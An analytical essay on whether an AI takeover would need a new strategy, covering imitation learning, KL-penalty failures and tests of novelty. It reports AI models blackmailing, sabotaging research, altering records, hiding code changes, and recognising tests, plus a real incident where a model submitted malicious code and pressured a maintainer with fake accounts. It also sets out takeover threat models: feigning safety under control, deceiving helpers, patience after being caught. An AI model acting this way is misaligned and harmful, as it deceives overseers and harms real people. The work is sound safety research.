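History is weak evidence about what people would do if they could take total control, because nobody has ever been able to. Similarly, if a shop's cashiers have never known the combination to the safe, their not having emptied it is little evidence of their honesty. Many rulers took as much territory as they could hold. An imitator that learned from them to take whatever it could get would fit the historical record as well as one that learned to stop short of taking everything.

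It is reasonable to guess that a sudden grab for total power would be out of character for a typical person, because most people want far less power than rulers do and people usually gain power slowly. But a language model can imitate many kinds of people, and some of them would probably take total power if offered it.

The premise about extinction is firmer, since hardly anyone wants their own family dead. But AI systems that gained permanent control and kept people alive would still have taken over, and Cohen and Hutter's conclusion only concerns systems that both take over and cause human extinction.

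An imitator with the abilities of one person would presumably fail at a takeover for the same reasons people have failed. But developers can run thousands of copies of a model at many times human speed, which puts even a faithful imitation in a position no person has been in.

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper rebuts six arguments that an imitator could go wrong, several of which involve a goal-directed process arising inside the imitator. One rebuttal relies on a lack of precedent. In all of the process's experience, its choices would have affected only a computation that ends when the model gives its answer. The simplest explanation of that experience includes no effect on the outside world, so the process would have no reason to look for a way to cause one. This is plausible for a program that only predicts text, but less convincing for an AI agent that edits files and sends messages during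 training, and so learns that its outputs have consequences.

Cohen and Hutter defend only imitation and say that other types of AI are a real worry. Today's language models first learn to imitate human text, but developers then train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards results whether or not a person would have acted the same way.

### Does staying close to trusted behaviour help?

Because rewards can teach a model unintended behaviour, developers commonly penalise it for behaving too differently from the imitative model it started as. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this safeguard can fail in new situations.

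The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the KL divergence. If the trained model takes action *a* with probability π(*a*) and the original imitator takes it with probability β(*a*), the divergence in bits is

KL(π‖β) = the sum over all actions of π(*a*) × log₂(π(*a*)/β(*a*)).

If the trained model always takes an action that the imitator would take one time in 1,000, the divergence is about 10 bits. If the imitator would never take the action, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit on the divergence rules out the action completely.

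The imitator only predicts what trusted people would do. Suppose those people would never take a certain action, but the imitator has too little data on them to rule it out and gives it a 1 percent chance. The imitator is still a good predictor, since the trusted people's divergence from it is only about 0.014 bits. A trained model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but the model's divergence from the trusted people is infinite because it takes the action one time in a hundred and they never do.

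The theorem shows how a model could exploit this gap. Cohen and colleagues call an event unprecedented if it has not happened before in the history the imitator has seen. Their example of an event is that the model's next action will probably send an email to the White House. They consider an ideal imitator that takes into account every computer program that could have produced the behaviour so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

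For any program that imitates the trusted people, there is a second program that does exactly the same until the unprecedented event happens, and afterwards does whatever earns a very high reward. Both make the same predictions before the event, so no amount of data from that period can favour either one. The second program is longer because it has to recognise the event and search for rewarding actions. If this takes Δ extra bits, the second program keeps at least 1/2^Δ of the first one's weight. A model trained for reward can then switch to the second program's behaviour for a total penalty of at most Δ bits.

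This is the puzzle about "grue" again, with an event in place of a date.

The extra length Δ has four parts: a description of the event, a description of the reward, a small constant for the search itself, and a technical term that sets how much reward to aim for. Suppose they add up to 30 bits. An imitator that only acted on its predictions would switch about once in a billion times. A model trained for reward could switch every time if its lifetime limit were 30 bits, even though that limit would seem very strict, averaging 0.0003 bits per action over 100,000 actions. This is why the same researchers can consider imitation safe and reinforcement learning on top of it dangerous.

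The theorem uses the shortest description under which the situation is new, because a longer description increases the penalty for the switch. As training data grows, fewer simple events remain new, but the change is extremely slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

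The theorem is about the model's restraint and assumes its ability. It is worrying only if the model can find a very rewarding strategy and such strategies are harmful. The ideal imitator also cannot run on a real computer, and a neural network might weigh explanations differently.

Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a model to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's. The teacher earned more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. Over the whole conversation, the teacher could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits.

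With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, which was worth half marks. The teacher used most of its 20 nats on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used very few nats. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of them on the same switch to empty replies and partly succeeded.

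If real teachers behaved this way in one conversation in 22,000, a model that imitated them perfectly could make the switch with a KL divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even so few teachers would keep silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." Another language model compared the conversations and rated Mixtral's own teacher above the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time.

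The experiment shows that a model can easily switch to simple behaviour that is rare in people. Nothing unprecedented happened in these conversations, so the experiment does not show that an unfamiliar event would trigger the switch.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. In a new situation the explanations would give different probabilities, so the imitator would often ask. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

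### How far can training take a model beyond human examples?

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, thinks an AI could do something impressive only by copying skilled people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. He thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from copying, and that as long as this is true they will never work things out far beyond what people have written.

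Byrnes illustrates the limit with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then looks for new science and technology. People have passed a similar test, since they developed everything from language to modern industry without anyone giving them examples. Byrnes thinks that language models as we know them could not pass it. He argues that a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people learning a branch of mathematics would learn the mathematics and the common misconceptions, but not how to invent a new field by itself.

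One objection is that people invent new fields, so a model that cannot is a bad imitator. On this view, current models cannot invent new fields because they imitate people incompletely, and better imitation might fix this.

Most of 2026's mathematical results came after Byrnes wrote in February. They make it harder to claim that models stay close to what people have already done. They do not refute him, though, because he means centuries of discoveries that build on each other, and the work on the Riemann hypothesis took weeks and drew on existing fields. His belief that reinforcement learning adds little is also open to question, since Yuan and colleagues' model learned from rewards to combine functions in ways it had barely learned from imitation.

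The sealed box doesn't support the sceptic's case, because a takeover would not necessarily require a thousand years of independent discovery. The AI systems could use the science and technology that people already have. Byrnes is not reassured by the limits of imitation either. He expects developers to keep looking until they find an AI that can go far beyond human examples by searching for what gets results, and he expects that AI to be ruthless by default.

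*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) describes how training might produce such an AI. In the scenario, a company trains a model called Alex to predict text and images, then to imitate people using a computer. Finally, it trains Alex by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics puzzles, games, programming and business advice.

She expects this variety to make Alex good at new situations. A model could memorise one newspaper's wedding announcements if it only had to predict those, but it cannot memorise everything it needs to predict many kinds of text very accurately. Training therefore pushes it towards general principles, such as how causes lead to effects, which also apply to cases outside the training data. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks then teaches Alex to plan, and the company rewards creative solutions because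 it wants Alex to do original research.

Cotra assumes this training would work and does not try to prove it. Sun and colleagues' small model is evidence against her assumption, since reinforcement learning on a familiar method hardly ever led it to a new one. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture shows that the strongest models of 2026 fit her assumption better.

Byrnes and Cotra disagree about language models, but both think an AI can go beyond human examples if it is trained on results or searches for ways to get them. So the sceptic's first premise, that a learned model has only habits, is most plausible for a model that only imitates, and becomes less plausible as developers train models more on results.

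### Which parts of a takeover would be new?

To take over, AI systems would probably have to acquire resources, gain access to things that people control, persuade or deceive people, avoid correction, and keep power when people resist. People have done all of these kinds of things, and there have been hundreds of attempted coups since 1950. AI systems have done some of them on a small scale, such as breaking into networks.

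An AI takeover as a whole has a precedent if it is described very coarsely. In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith compared it to the relationship between humans and chimpanzees. Humans have gained most of the power over other species, although no single person did this and humanity never coordinated to do it. A listener objected that people never rose up against the chimpanzees in a single event, and Carlsmith agreed that the analogy has many limits. The analogy suggests that a more capable group can end up in control, but it doesn't provide a strategy that anyone could follow.

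Ruling without people's cooperation is the part of an AI takeover most likely to be new. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey, and every ruler has eventually died. To stay in control permanently, AI systems would have to either run power stations and chip factories without human help or make people work for them indefinitely, and nobody has done either.

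AI systems might be able to acquire this ability, just as the 2001 hijackers learned to fly. Companies are already trying to automate factories and research for commercial reasons. In Cotra's scenario, people put many copies of Alex in charge of advancing technology long before Alex turns against them. If that happened, people would already have built a way for the AI systems to manage without human help.

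The combination of steps would almost certainly be new too, but that might not make them hard to carry out. A plan might divide into tasks so routine that each copy of a model only sees familiar inputs, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Somebody still has to work out how to divide the plan, and in the espionage campaign of 2025, people did that.

Scale matters if it changes how the steps of a plan depend on each other, and in a takeover it probably does. Conquerors have usually relied on outsiders. When the Aztec capital fell in 1521, most of the fighters on the winning side were the Aztecs' local enemies, who far outnumbered the Spanish. Coup leaders can hope that foreign governments won't intervene. In a takeover of all humanity, everybody who helped would also lose control, so helpers would have to be deceived, coerced or indifferent to the result. This is a fairly small change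 in strategy, since people have often helped a leader who later turned on them.

It is also hard to predict how people would respond to something that has never happened. A chess program can handle positions nobody has seen because the rules let it calculate the possible replies, but no such rules limit how people could respond to a takeover. Other AI systems might respond too, and there is even less experience of how they would behave. The planner could predict people's behavior more easily until they noticed something unusual, because they would still be acting in familiar ways.

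Finally, a planner might get only one attempt. This makes a plan less likely to work, but it doesn't make the strategy new, since people who tried to assassinate a king also rarely got a second try. One failed attempt also might not end the danger. Cotra suggests that if people caught Alex trying to seize control and punished it through training, it might learn to be more patient. Developers will also keep building new systems. If 20 successive systems each had a 2 percent chance of taking over, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 33 percent.

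### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

The sentence "a takeover would be unprecedented" can be about details, the outcome or the strategy.

| What is new | Is a takeover unprecedented in this sense? | Does this suggest that a model would fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Details, such as wording and dates | Yes, but so is an email written tomorrow | No |
| Outcome | Yes, nobody has ever controlled all of humanity | Only if the outcome requires a new strategy |
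| Strategy | Disputed | Yes, if the model cannot find or carry out new strategies |

The argument from lack of precedent depends on the claim that an AI takeover would be new in strategy. It is persuasive partly because a takeover would obviously be new as an outcome, and people can easily move from that claim to the one about strategy without noticing. The first moon landing, in July 1969, was unprecedented as an outcome, but astronauts had practised most of the steps. Two months earlier, another crew had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

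It is hard to settle whether a takeover would need a new strategy, because nobody has a workable plan to examine. There might also be several ways to take over, and the sceptic has to show that all of them require a new strategy.

Ambitious people have used the familiar strategies for thousands of years, and none has gained control of the whole world. This is the sceptic's best evidence, and it is a good reason to think those strategies are not enough for people. But a strategy that fails for one slow, mortal person could work for thousands of fast copies of a model, just as an attacker who breaks into 1,000 companies on the first day can succeed where a slower one would fail.

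Even if the sceptic is right that a takeover would require a new strategy, the argument fails if models can find one. Models have found approaches in mathematics that specialists had missed, though they could check their work more easily than a planner with human opponents often could.

### Would a model's restraint carry over?

If an unprecedented situation can make a model's abilities fail, it may also make the model stop refusing harmful actions. Developers train models to refuse such actions, but every training example comes from a situation in which the model cannot take over. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls these situations safe inputs. A dangerous input gives the AI a real chance of taking control. Developers cannot safely test how a model behaves on dangerous inputs, because they might not be able to correct a failure.

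Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". He does not think it has to be very difficult on its own. He is confident that his friend Bob would not kill him if given the chance, even though Bob has never had one. Engineers also got the moon landing right on the first real attempt. And a model only has to be safe in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that even an AI with alien motivations could follow instructions safely in those dangerous situations.

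Carlsmith can trust Bob partly because he knows a lot about people in general. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems, though developers can test a model in many more situations than anyone could test a person. These tests are less informative than they could be because people may be unable to judge whether a model has behaved well in complicated work, and they do not fully understand how it makes decisions. The model might also be trying to pass the tests to gain an opportunity later.

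Cotra's scenario is an example of the last problem. Alex earns the most reward by appearing safe while people control it, but once they have lost control, it can earn more by controlling the rewards itself. Its good behaviour in the laboratory would fit the rules "behave well" and "behave well while people can correct you" equally well. If Alex had learned the second rule, turning against people would be consistent with that rule and not a failure to generalise.

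There is some reason to expect a model's ability to carry over to new situations further than its restraint. A bad plan tends to fail wherever a model tries it, so training on results corrects poor planning across many kinds of task, but training corrects bad motives only where people notice them. A model that stayed competent in a new situation but was no longer safe would be the most dangerous case.

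Anthropic has tested how far a model's training to refuse temptations carries over to other fictional situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios in which a model could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something harmful in 22 percent of them. After training on about 10,000 examples in which the model refused very similar temptations, the rate fell only to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with more examples.

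Kutasov and colleagues achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text, using quite different examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. This model also did better on a broader set of safety tests. So restraint can carry over to situations that look very different from the training examples, particularly if the training teaches a model why an action is wrong.

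A model's restraint can also be narrow. Anthropic reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate to nearly zero by training it on imitations of the test scenarios. But it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from those scenarios. In another test, changing only a surface detail weakened restraint. Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

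Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures happened because almost all the safety training consisted of conversations without tools. When the scenario gave the model tools and a dramatic conflict, the model treated it as the start of a story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. Cohen and Hutter had considered such confusion unlikely unless somebody deliberately set up a story. The test scenarios were fictional, so the model was partly right, but it responded by imitating the AI characters in its training data, many of which behave badly.

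Good examples alone may not determine what a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing different values, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models applied different values in new situations. Like King and Zeng's two curves, they fitted the same examples but differed elsewhere.

A low rate of misbehaviour in a test can also be misleading. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour but had realised when it was being tested. And after Anthropic had largely fixed the blackmail problem, its researchers found new failures in other simulated workplaces, including an agent that altered records and one that hid a change to a program.

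In December 2026, Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey said the company's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a more pessimistic judgement than Anthropic's results with ethical advice suggested seven months earlier.

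All these tests used fictional situations, so they don't show what a model does when it can harm someone real. An accident in July 2026 provided some evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its safeguards against cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the accident to weak operational security and to the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

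*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports what happened when researchers later replayed the scenario. In some versions they told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The model could evidently recognise the harm, so teaching it to give the right answer had not been enough to make it act on that answer.

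The model may not have believed what the researchers told it, or it may have believed them but cared more about finishing its task. The first explanation is not reassuring, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a test could do real damage. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse in a situation they believed was real.

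## What tests would show the level at which a plan is new to a model?

A plan can be routine for one model and new to another, so nobody can tell how new it is just by reading it. Researchers can search a model's training text for precedents, vary one aspect of a task at a time, control what the model learns from, or ask people to judge plans under fixed rules, though all of these methods can mislead.

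### Searching the training text

The simplest search checks whether each run of, say, five words in a plan occurs anywhere in the training text. A plan counts as newer when more of its runs are missing.

The share of a plan's five-word runs that don't appear in the training text can easily overstate how new the plan is. A 100-word plan contains 96 runs of five words. If somebody copies a plan from the training text and replaces every fifth word with a synonym, every run contains exactly one changed word, so the share counted as new could rise from 0 to 100 percent.

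Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, compared how rare an expression's wording was with whether professional writers judged it creative. The 26 writers read short passages of fiction, some from the *New Yorker* and some by language models. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed original. Expressions with rarer wording were more likely to be judged creative, but the writers judged only about 9 percent of those in the rarest quarter creative. About a quarter of the creative expressions had more ordinary wording than average, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here." In the text by open models, expressions with rarer wording also tended to fit their context less well.

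Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched by meaning instead. Their software turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The novelty of an output *y* is then

the smallest value of 1 − cos(*y*, *d*) over all passages *d* in the training text,

where cos is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Similarity scores vary with length and subject, so the researchers divide each one by the typical score of comparable human writing. A result of 1 means that the model's text is as close to the training text as the human writing is, and a higher result means that it is closer.

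They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training text. When continuing a passage written by a person, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly more. Both stayed closer to their training text when they had no passage to continue. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems were closer to the training text than correct answers to general questions, probably because there are fewer ways to write out a calculation.

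An example from Davydov and colleagues shows how the measure can mislead. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, a SmolLM2 model replied that it is not harmful, which scored 4.88. A version trained further to follow instructions warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. The researchers counted both answers as correct. But the reference answer was that gum passes through, and blockages are rare, so the second answer looked more novel but was more misleading. Because nonsense can score as novel, the researchers kept only correct answers in this part of the study, but that filter depends on accurate marking.

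A search by meaning can find a reworded plan, but it can also miss a strategy that two plans share, or match plans whose strategies differ. The general's attack on the fortress and the doctor's treatment of the tumour have the same strategy, but searches from a text about soldiers and a text about rays would probably return quite different lists. Two plans for a wedding where the guests cook would return similar lists even if, in one of them, the ingredients were sent out after the guests had left home.

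Human experts can compare methods directly. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents, mostly proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method matches one or two earlier papers). Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5. Those authors confirmed that 24 percent of the documents had copied or borrowed heavily. The figure was 36 percent when cases where the authors could not be reached were included.

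One proposal described a "resonance graph" where the earlier paper had a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of its method matched too. Reviewers in a previous study, who were rating the proposal's novelty and feasibility, had missed the match. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their experts to assume plagiarism, which may have made them too suspicious. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier paper lowered the score by two points or more. The experts had no human-written proposals for comparison, so the study cannot show whether AI borrows more than researchers do.

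Software did much worse at finding sources. Gupta and Pruthi had the model GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. GPT-4o recognised the copying 89 percent of the time when it was shown a proposal and its source together, but only 68.5 percent of the time when it first had to find the source in a database. Gupta and Pruthi also tested two other tools, OpenScholar and Turnitin, on 36 sources, and neither tool found any of them.

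So a match is much stronger evidence than a failed search. A match shows the plan has a precedent, though the model may have arrived at it independently. If the search finds nothing, a precedent may still exist in different words or in a document nobody thought to check.

### Varying the surface and the structure separately

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by measuring success instead of resemblance. Suppose a model has learned to plan catered weddings in France. Testers ask it to plan 400 weddings, 100 for each combination of a familiar or new country and a familiar or new way of organising the food. The table gives invented success rates in percent.

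| | France (familiar surface) | Portugal (new surface) |
|---|---|---|
| A caterer cooks (familiar structure) | 80 | 76 |
| Guests cook for each other (new structure) | 35 | 31 |

Moving the wedding to Portugal lowers success by 4 points regardless of who cooks, and having the guests cook lowers it by 45 points in either country. Novelty for this model should therefore be judged by structure, which is the level that predicts success. With 100 weddings of each kind, both estimates have a margin of error of about 9 points, so the effect of structure is clear, but the effect of the country could be anything from zero to 13 points.

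The two drops in success rate may not simply add up. If the success rate with both new were 10 percent instead of 31, a new country would lower it by 4 points with a caterer and by 25 points without one. Perhaps the model could adapt to the new structure only in familiar surroundings, much as people notice an analogy more easily when the two situations look alike. A tester who reported only the average drop from a new surface would miss this difference.

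Weddings where guests cook may simply be harder to plan. To check this, testers can train a second copy of the model only on those weddings, then have both copies plan weddings where guests cook and weddings where they don't.

| | Tested on catered weddings | Tested on guest-cooked weddings |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on catered weddings | 80 | 35 |
| Copy trained on guest-cooked weddings | 38 | 77 |

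The copies average 78.5 percent on the kind of wedding they practised and 36.5 percent on the other kind, a gap of 42 points. They average 59 percent on catered weddings and 56 percent on guest-cooked ones, a gap of only 3 points. Nearly all of the first model's difficulty therefore comes from lack of practice.

This design only works if the testers know what the model's training covered. OMEGA controls the practice problems, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text before any practice begins. Testers can get around this by inventing the material, as Yuan and colleagues did with their string functions. Even then, the earlier text may contain the same structure under other names.

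People can also dispute the labels, as with the number of wedding guests. Testers should therefore write down in advance which changes they count as structural. They should also try several examples of each, since a single odd example could otherwise account for all 45 points.

A success rate of 35 percent may also be enough when failures are harmless and easy to recognise, since at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 88 percent of the time.

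### Removing a subject from training

A more direct way to make something new to a model is to leave it out of the training data. The Chinese AI company Moonshot did something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks because anyone would be able to download the model. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the full data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released model and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

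Most of the improvement over K3 therefore did not depend on the removed material. The score rose by 57.2 points with that material and by 47.7 points without it, or 83 percent as much. Moonshot had kept the general programming tasks, and much of exploiting a flaw is understanding how programs work. This suggests that a model can become good at attacks mainly by learning from other material.

But this was not a clean experiment. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot removed security data from two late stages of training, mid-training and reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro started with some hacking ability because it was built on K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. Ordinary programming data also contains many descriptions of security flaws and their fixes, and some of these may have remained after the removal.

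The test may make the drop in score look small because it counted a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, scores of 90.5 and 81 percent would correspond to about 54 and 43 percent per attempt, a gap of 12 points instead of 9.5. The removal also doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The model received the program's source code and a short hint about a flaw that was already public, so the test measures whether it can carry out a known kind of attack and provides little evidence of whether it can devise a new one.

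Researchers have run cleaner experiments with smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, training otherwise similar models with and without medical text in their data. The largest models trained without it scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. These models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation.

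Together with Kimi's small loss, this might mean that removal hurts more when a task requires particular facts. Nobody can work out the name of a drug from general principles, but a good programmer can often work out how a program will fail. The comparison is only suggestive because Rathi and Radford's largest models had 1.8 billion parameters, while Kimi has nearly 3 trillion, and Moonshot made its cuts much later in training.

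A model can also use information about a subject that was left out of its training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text on biology that could be misused. The filtered models did poorly on questions about that material, but they could use the information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A model that can search the web may therefore not need a precedent in its training data if there is one online.

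The way researchers remove a subject also affects the test. They can train a finished model to suppress what it knows, but a little further training often brings the knowledge back, so it was never absent. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also pushed the model away from medical knowledge throughout its initial training. To predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, their model then needed over 20 times as much medical text as one that had only been filtered. This resistance to relearning is useful for safety, but it makes for a worse test of novelty, because the training against medical knowledge slows learning more than ignorance alone would.

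Filters can also miss some of the material they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short quotations scattered through English documents. If a filtered model succeeds, critics can always suspect that it learned from similar leftovers.

None of these experiments removed a strategy. O'Brien and colleagues first searched for documents with at least two terms from a list, which works for a subject with its own vocabulary. A filter that removed the strategy of sending many weak forces to one point from different directions would have to find it in stories about generals, doctors, firefighters and anything else, while leaving the rest of warfare and medicine in place. A language model could help label such passages, but the filter would then depend on how that model classifies shared structure.

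### Training only on old text

Ending a model's training text at a cutoff date removes later ideas on every subject. If a model trained only on text written through 1913 could describe a workable invention from 1930, it would have gone beyond its training text in a way that historians could check. Asking a modern model to imagine the past is no substitute. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which presents a model trained on British and other writing from 1800 to 1875, argues that modern models cannot exclude later knowledge and so produce historical style with present-day assumptions.

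Several groups have trained models of this kind from scratch. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built one, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913* and compared it with others on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would get about 25 percent right. Qwen3-4B is a small modern model.

| Model | Training text | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions (%) | Harder questions (%) |
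|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 | 30 | 22 |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 | 37 | 24 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 43 | 28 |
| Talkie-1930 | Up to 1930 | 13 | 56 | 36 |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 | 77 | 52 |

These scores make a failure to invent hard to interpret. A model that barely beats guessing on school science would probably not invent much even with every precedent in its data. Some of the questions may use terms or facts missing from the older models' training data, which would make those models look weaker than they are. Testers should still first ask a low-scoring model to explain inventions from before its cutoff, because if it cannot do that, its failure on later ones means little.

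A success would be hard to interpret if later text had leaked into the training data. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie-1930 could name the US president of 1936, and that TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". Later text can get in through modern labels and notes in old books, or when a model is trained to answer questions, usually with answers written by modern people or models. For TypewriterLM, the researchers therefore built the answers from passages written before 1913 and allowed hardly any words from outside each passage.

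A test of the cutoff used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured the probability each model assigned to a description of each event. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model showed no such drop. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of Classical Chinese, uses long annals compiled after the cutoff. These annals describe events from before and after the cutoff in the same kind of prose, so a change in writing style is less likely to explain the drop.

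These results show that the cutoffs mostly work, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether the models can invent anything. To test that, researchers would have to search for early proposals of an idea, as patent examiners do. Frank Whittle patented his jet engine in 1930, but the French engineer René Lorin had published the idea of a simpler jet engine by 1913, so a model that proposed jet propulsion might be repeating Lorin.

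The wording of the question can also reveal the answer. Someone who asks a model how hot gas from a nozzle could drive an aeroplane has already supplied most of the invention. A fairer test would be to ask the model how aeroplanes might fly faster. Judges would then assess every reply, including the useless ones, because a few of 10,000 suggestions would resemble later inventions by luck.

The mathematical results of 2026 pass a version of this test with the cutoff at the present day. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture, no existing text contained the disproof, so the answer could not have leaked into the training data. Researchers could use models trained on old text to extend the test to engineering and medicine, where it normally takes years to find out whether a new idea works.

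### Asking independent judges

People can also judge a plan's structure directly. The testers first choose the level of detail at which to compare plans. For example, they might decide that a step has a precedent if an earlier plan contains the same kind of step, even if the place, people or amounts differ. Several judges then separately divide each plan into steps, note which steps depend on which, and mark each step and dependency as old or new. The judges should not know whether a person or a model wrote the plan, or whether it worked.

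For the wedding where guests cook, the judges would probably mark buying ingredients and sending parcels as old, but the rule that the parcels must arrive before the guests travel might be new. If the testers chose the level at which to judge newness only after reading the plan, they could get whichever answer they preferred.

The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

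κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two judges label 100 steps and each marks 8 as new. They agree on 90 steps, including 3 that both mark as new, and disagree on the other 10. Two judges who each picked 8 steps at random would agree on about 85 percent of all steps, so κ is only 0.32. Assuming that chance agreement is 50 percent, as it would be for judges who tossed coins, would give a misleadingly high κ of 0.8.

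Saakyan and colleagues used the coin-toss version of κ and reported an average of 0.78 for whether an expression was original. They preferred this version because the other can be unfairly low when one label is rare, and their writers marked only about 7 percent of expressions as original. That choice is reasonable, but when very few steps are new, a study should also report how often judges marked the same steps as new.

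Judges can agree and still be wrong, since they may all be unaware of the same precedent. Their instructions also matter, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts showed by finding copying that earlier reviewers had missed. One could tell half the judges to look for precedents and the other half to look for novelty. If the two groups gave very different answers, the rules for judging novelty would be too vague to settle the question.

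If a plan counts as new whenever at least one of its dependencies is new, nearly every long plan will count as new, including plans that are easy to carry out. For example, if every dependency independently had a 95 percent chance of having a precedent, a plan with 40 dependencies would contain at least one new one 87 percent of the time. It is more useful to record which new parts the plan cannot do without, and then check whether models fail at those parts more often than at the old ones.

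### Closed data and the takeover that nobody can test

The companies behind the strongest models do not publish their training text, so Saakyan and colleagues limited their main study to open models. Outsiders can search the web instead, but they cannot know what a company bought, generated or filtered out. A company could let auditors submit a plan and see only the closest passages in the training text, which would reveal little of the other text. It could also train versions of a model with and without text on a subject, though this would be very expensive for the largest models.

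Even with open data, testers cannot safely attempt a takeover, so they must use harmless tasks that seem to have the same structure. They might invent a board game in which a player needs helpers who would lose if they understood the plan, has to act before the other players notice, and gets one attempt. Whether such a game has the same structure as a takeover is a matter of judgement.

Experiments can test part of that judgement. Suppose the judges agree that ten harmless tasks in different settings have the same structure. If a model succeeds 55 to 65 percent of the time on each task, that structure is a good guide to its performance. If its success rate ranges from 10 to 90 percent across the tasks, the judges have left out something important, and the results would be a poor basis for predicting anything larger.

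Even if results on the ten tasks were consistent, applying them to a real takeover would require a large extrapolation. The model might recognise the tasks as games and behave differently than it would in a real attempt. The opponents would either follow rules the designers wrote or be volunteers with little to lose, and a few dozen players cannot react in all the ways billions of people could.
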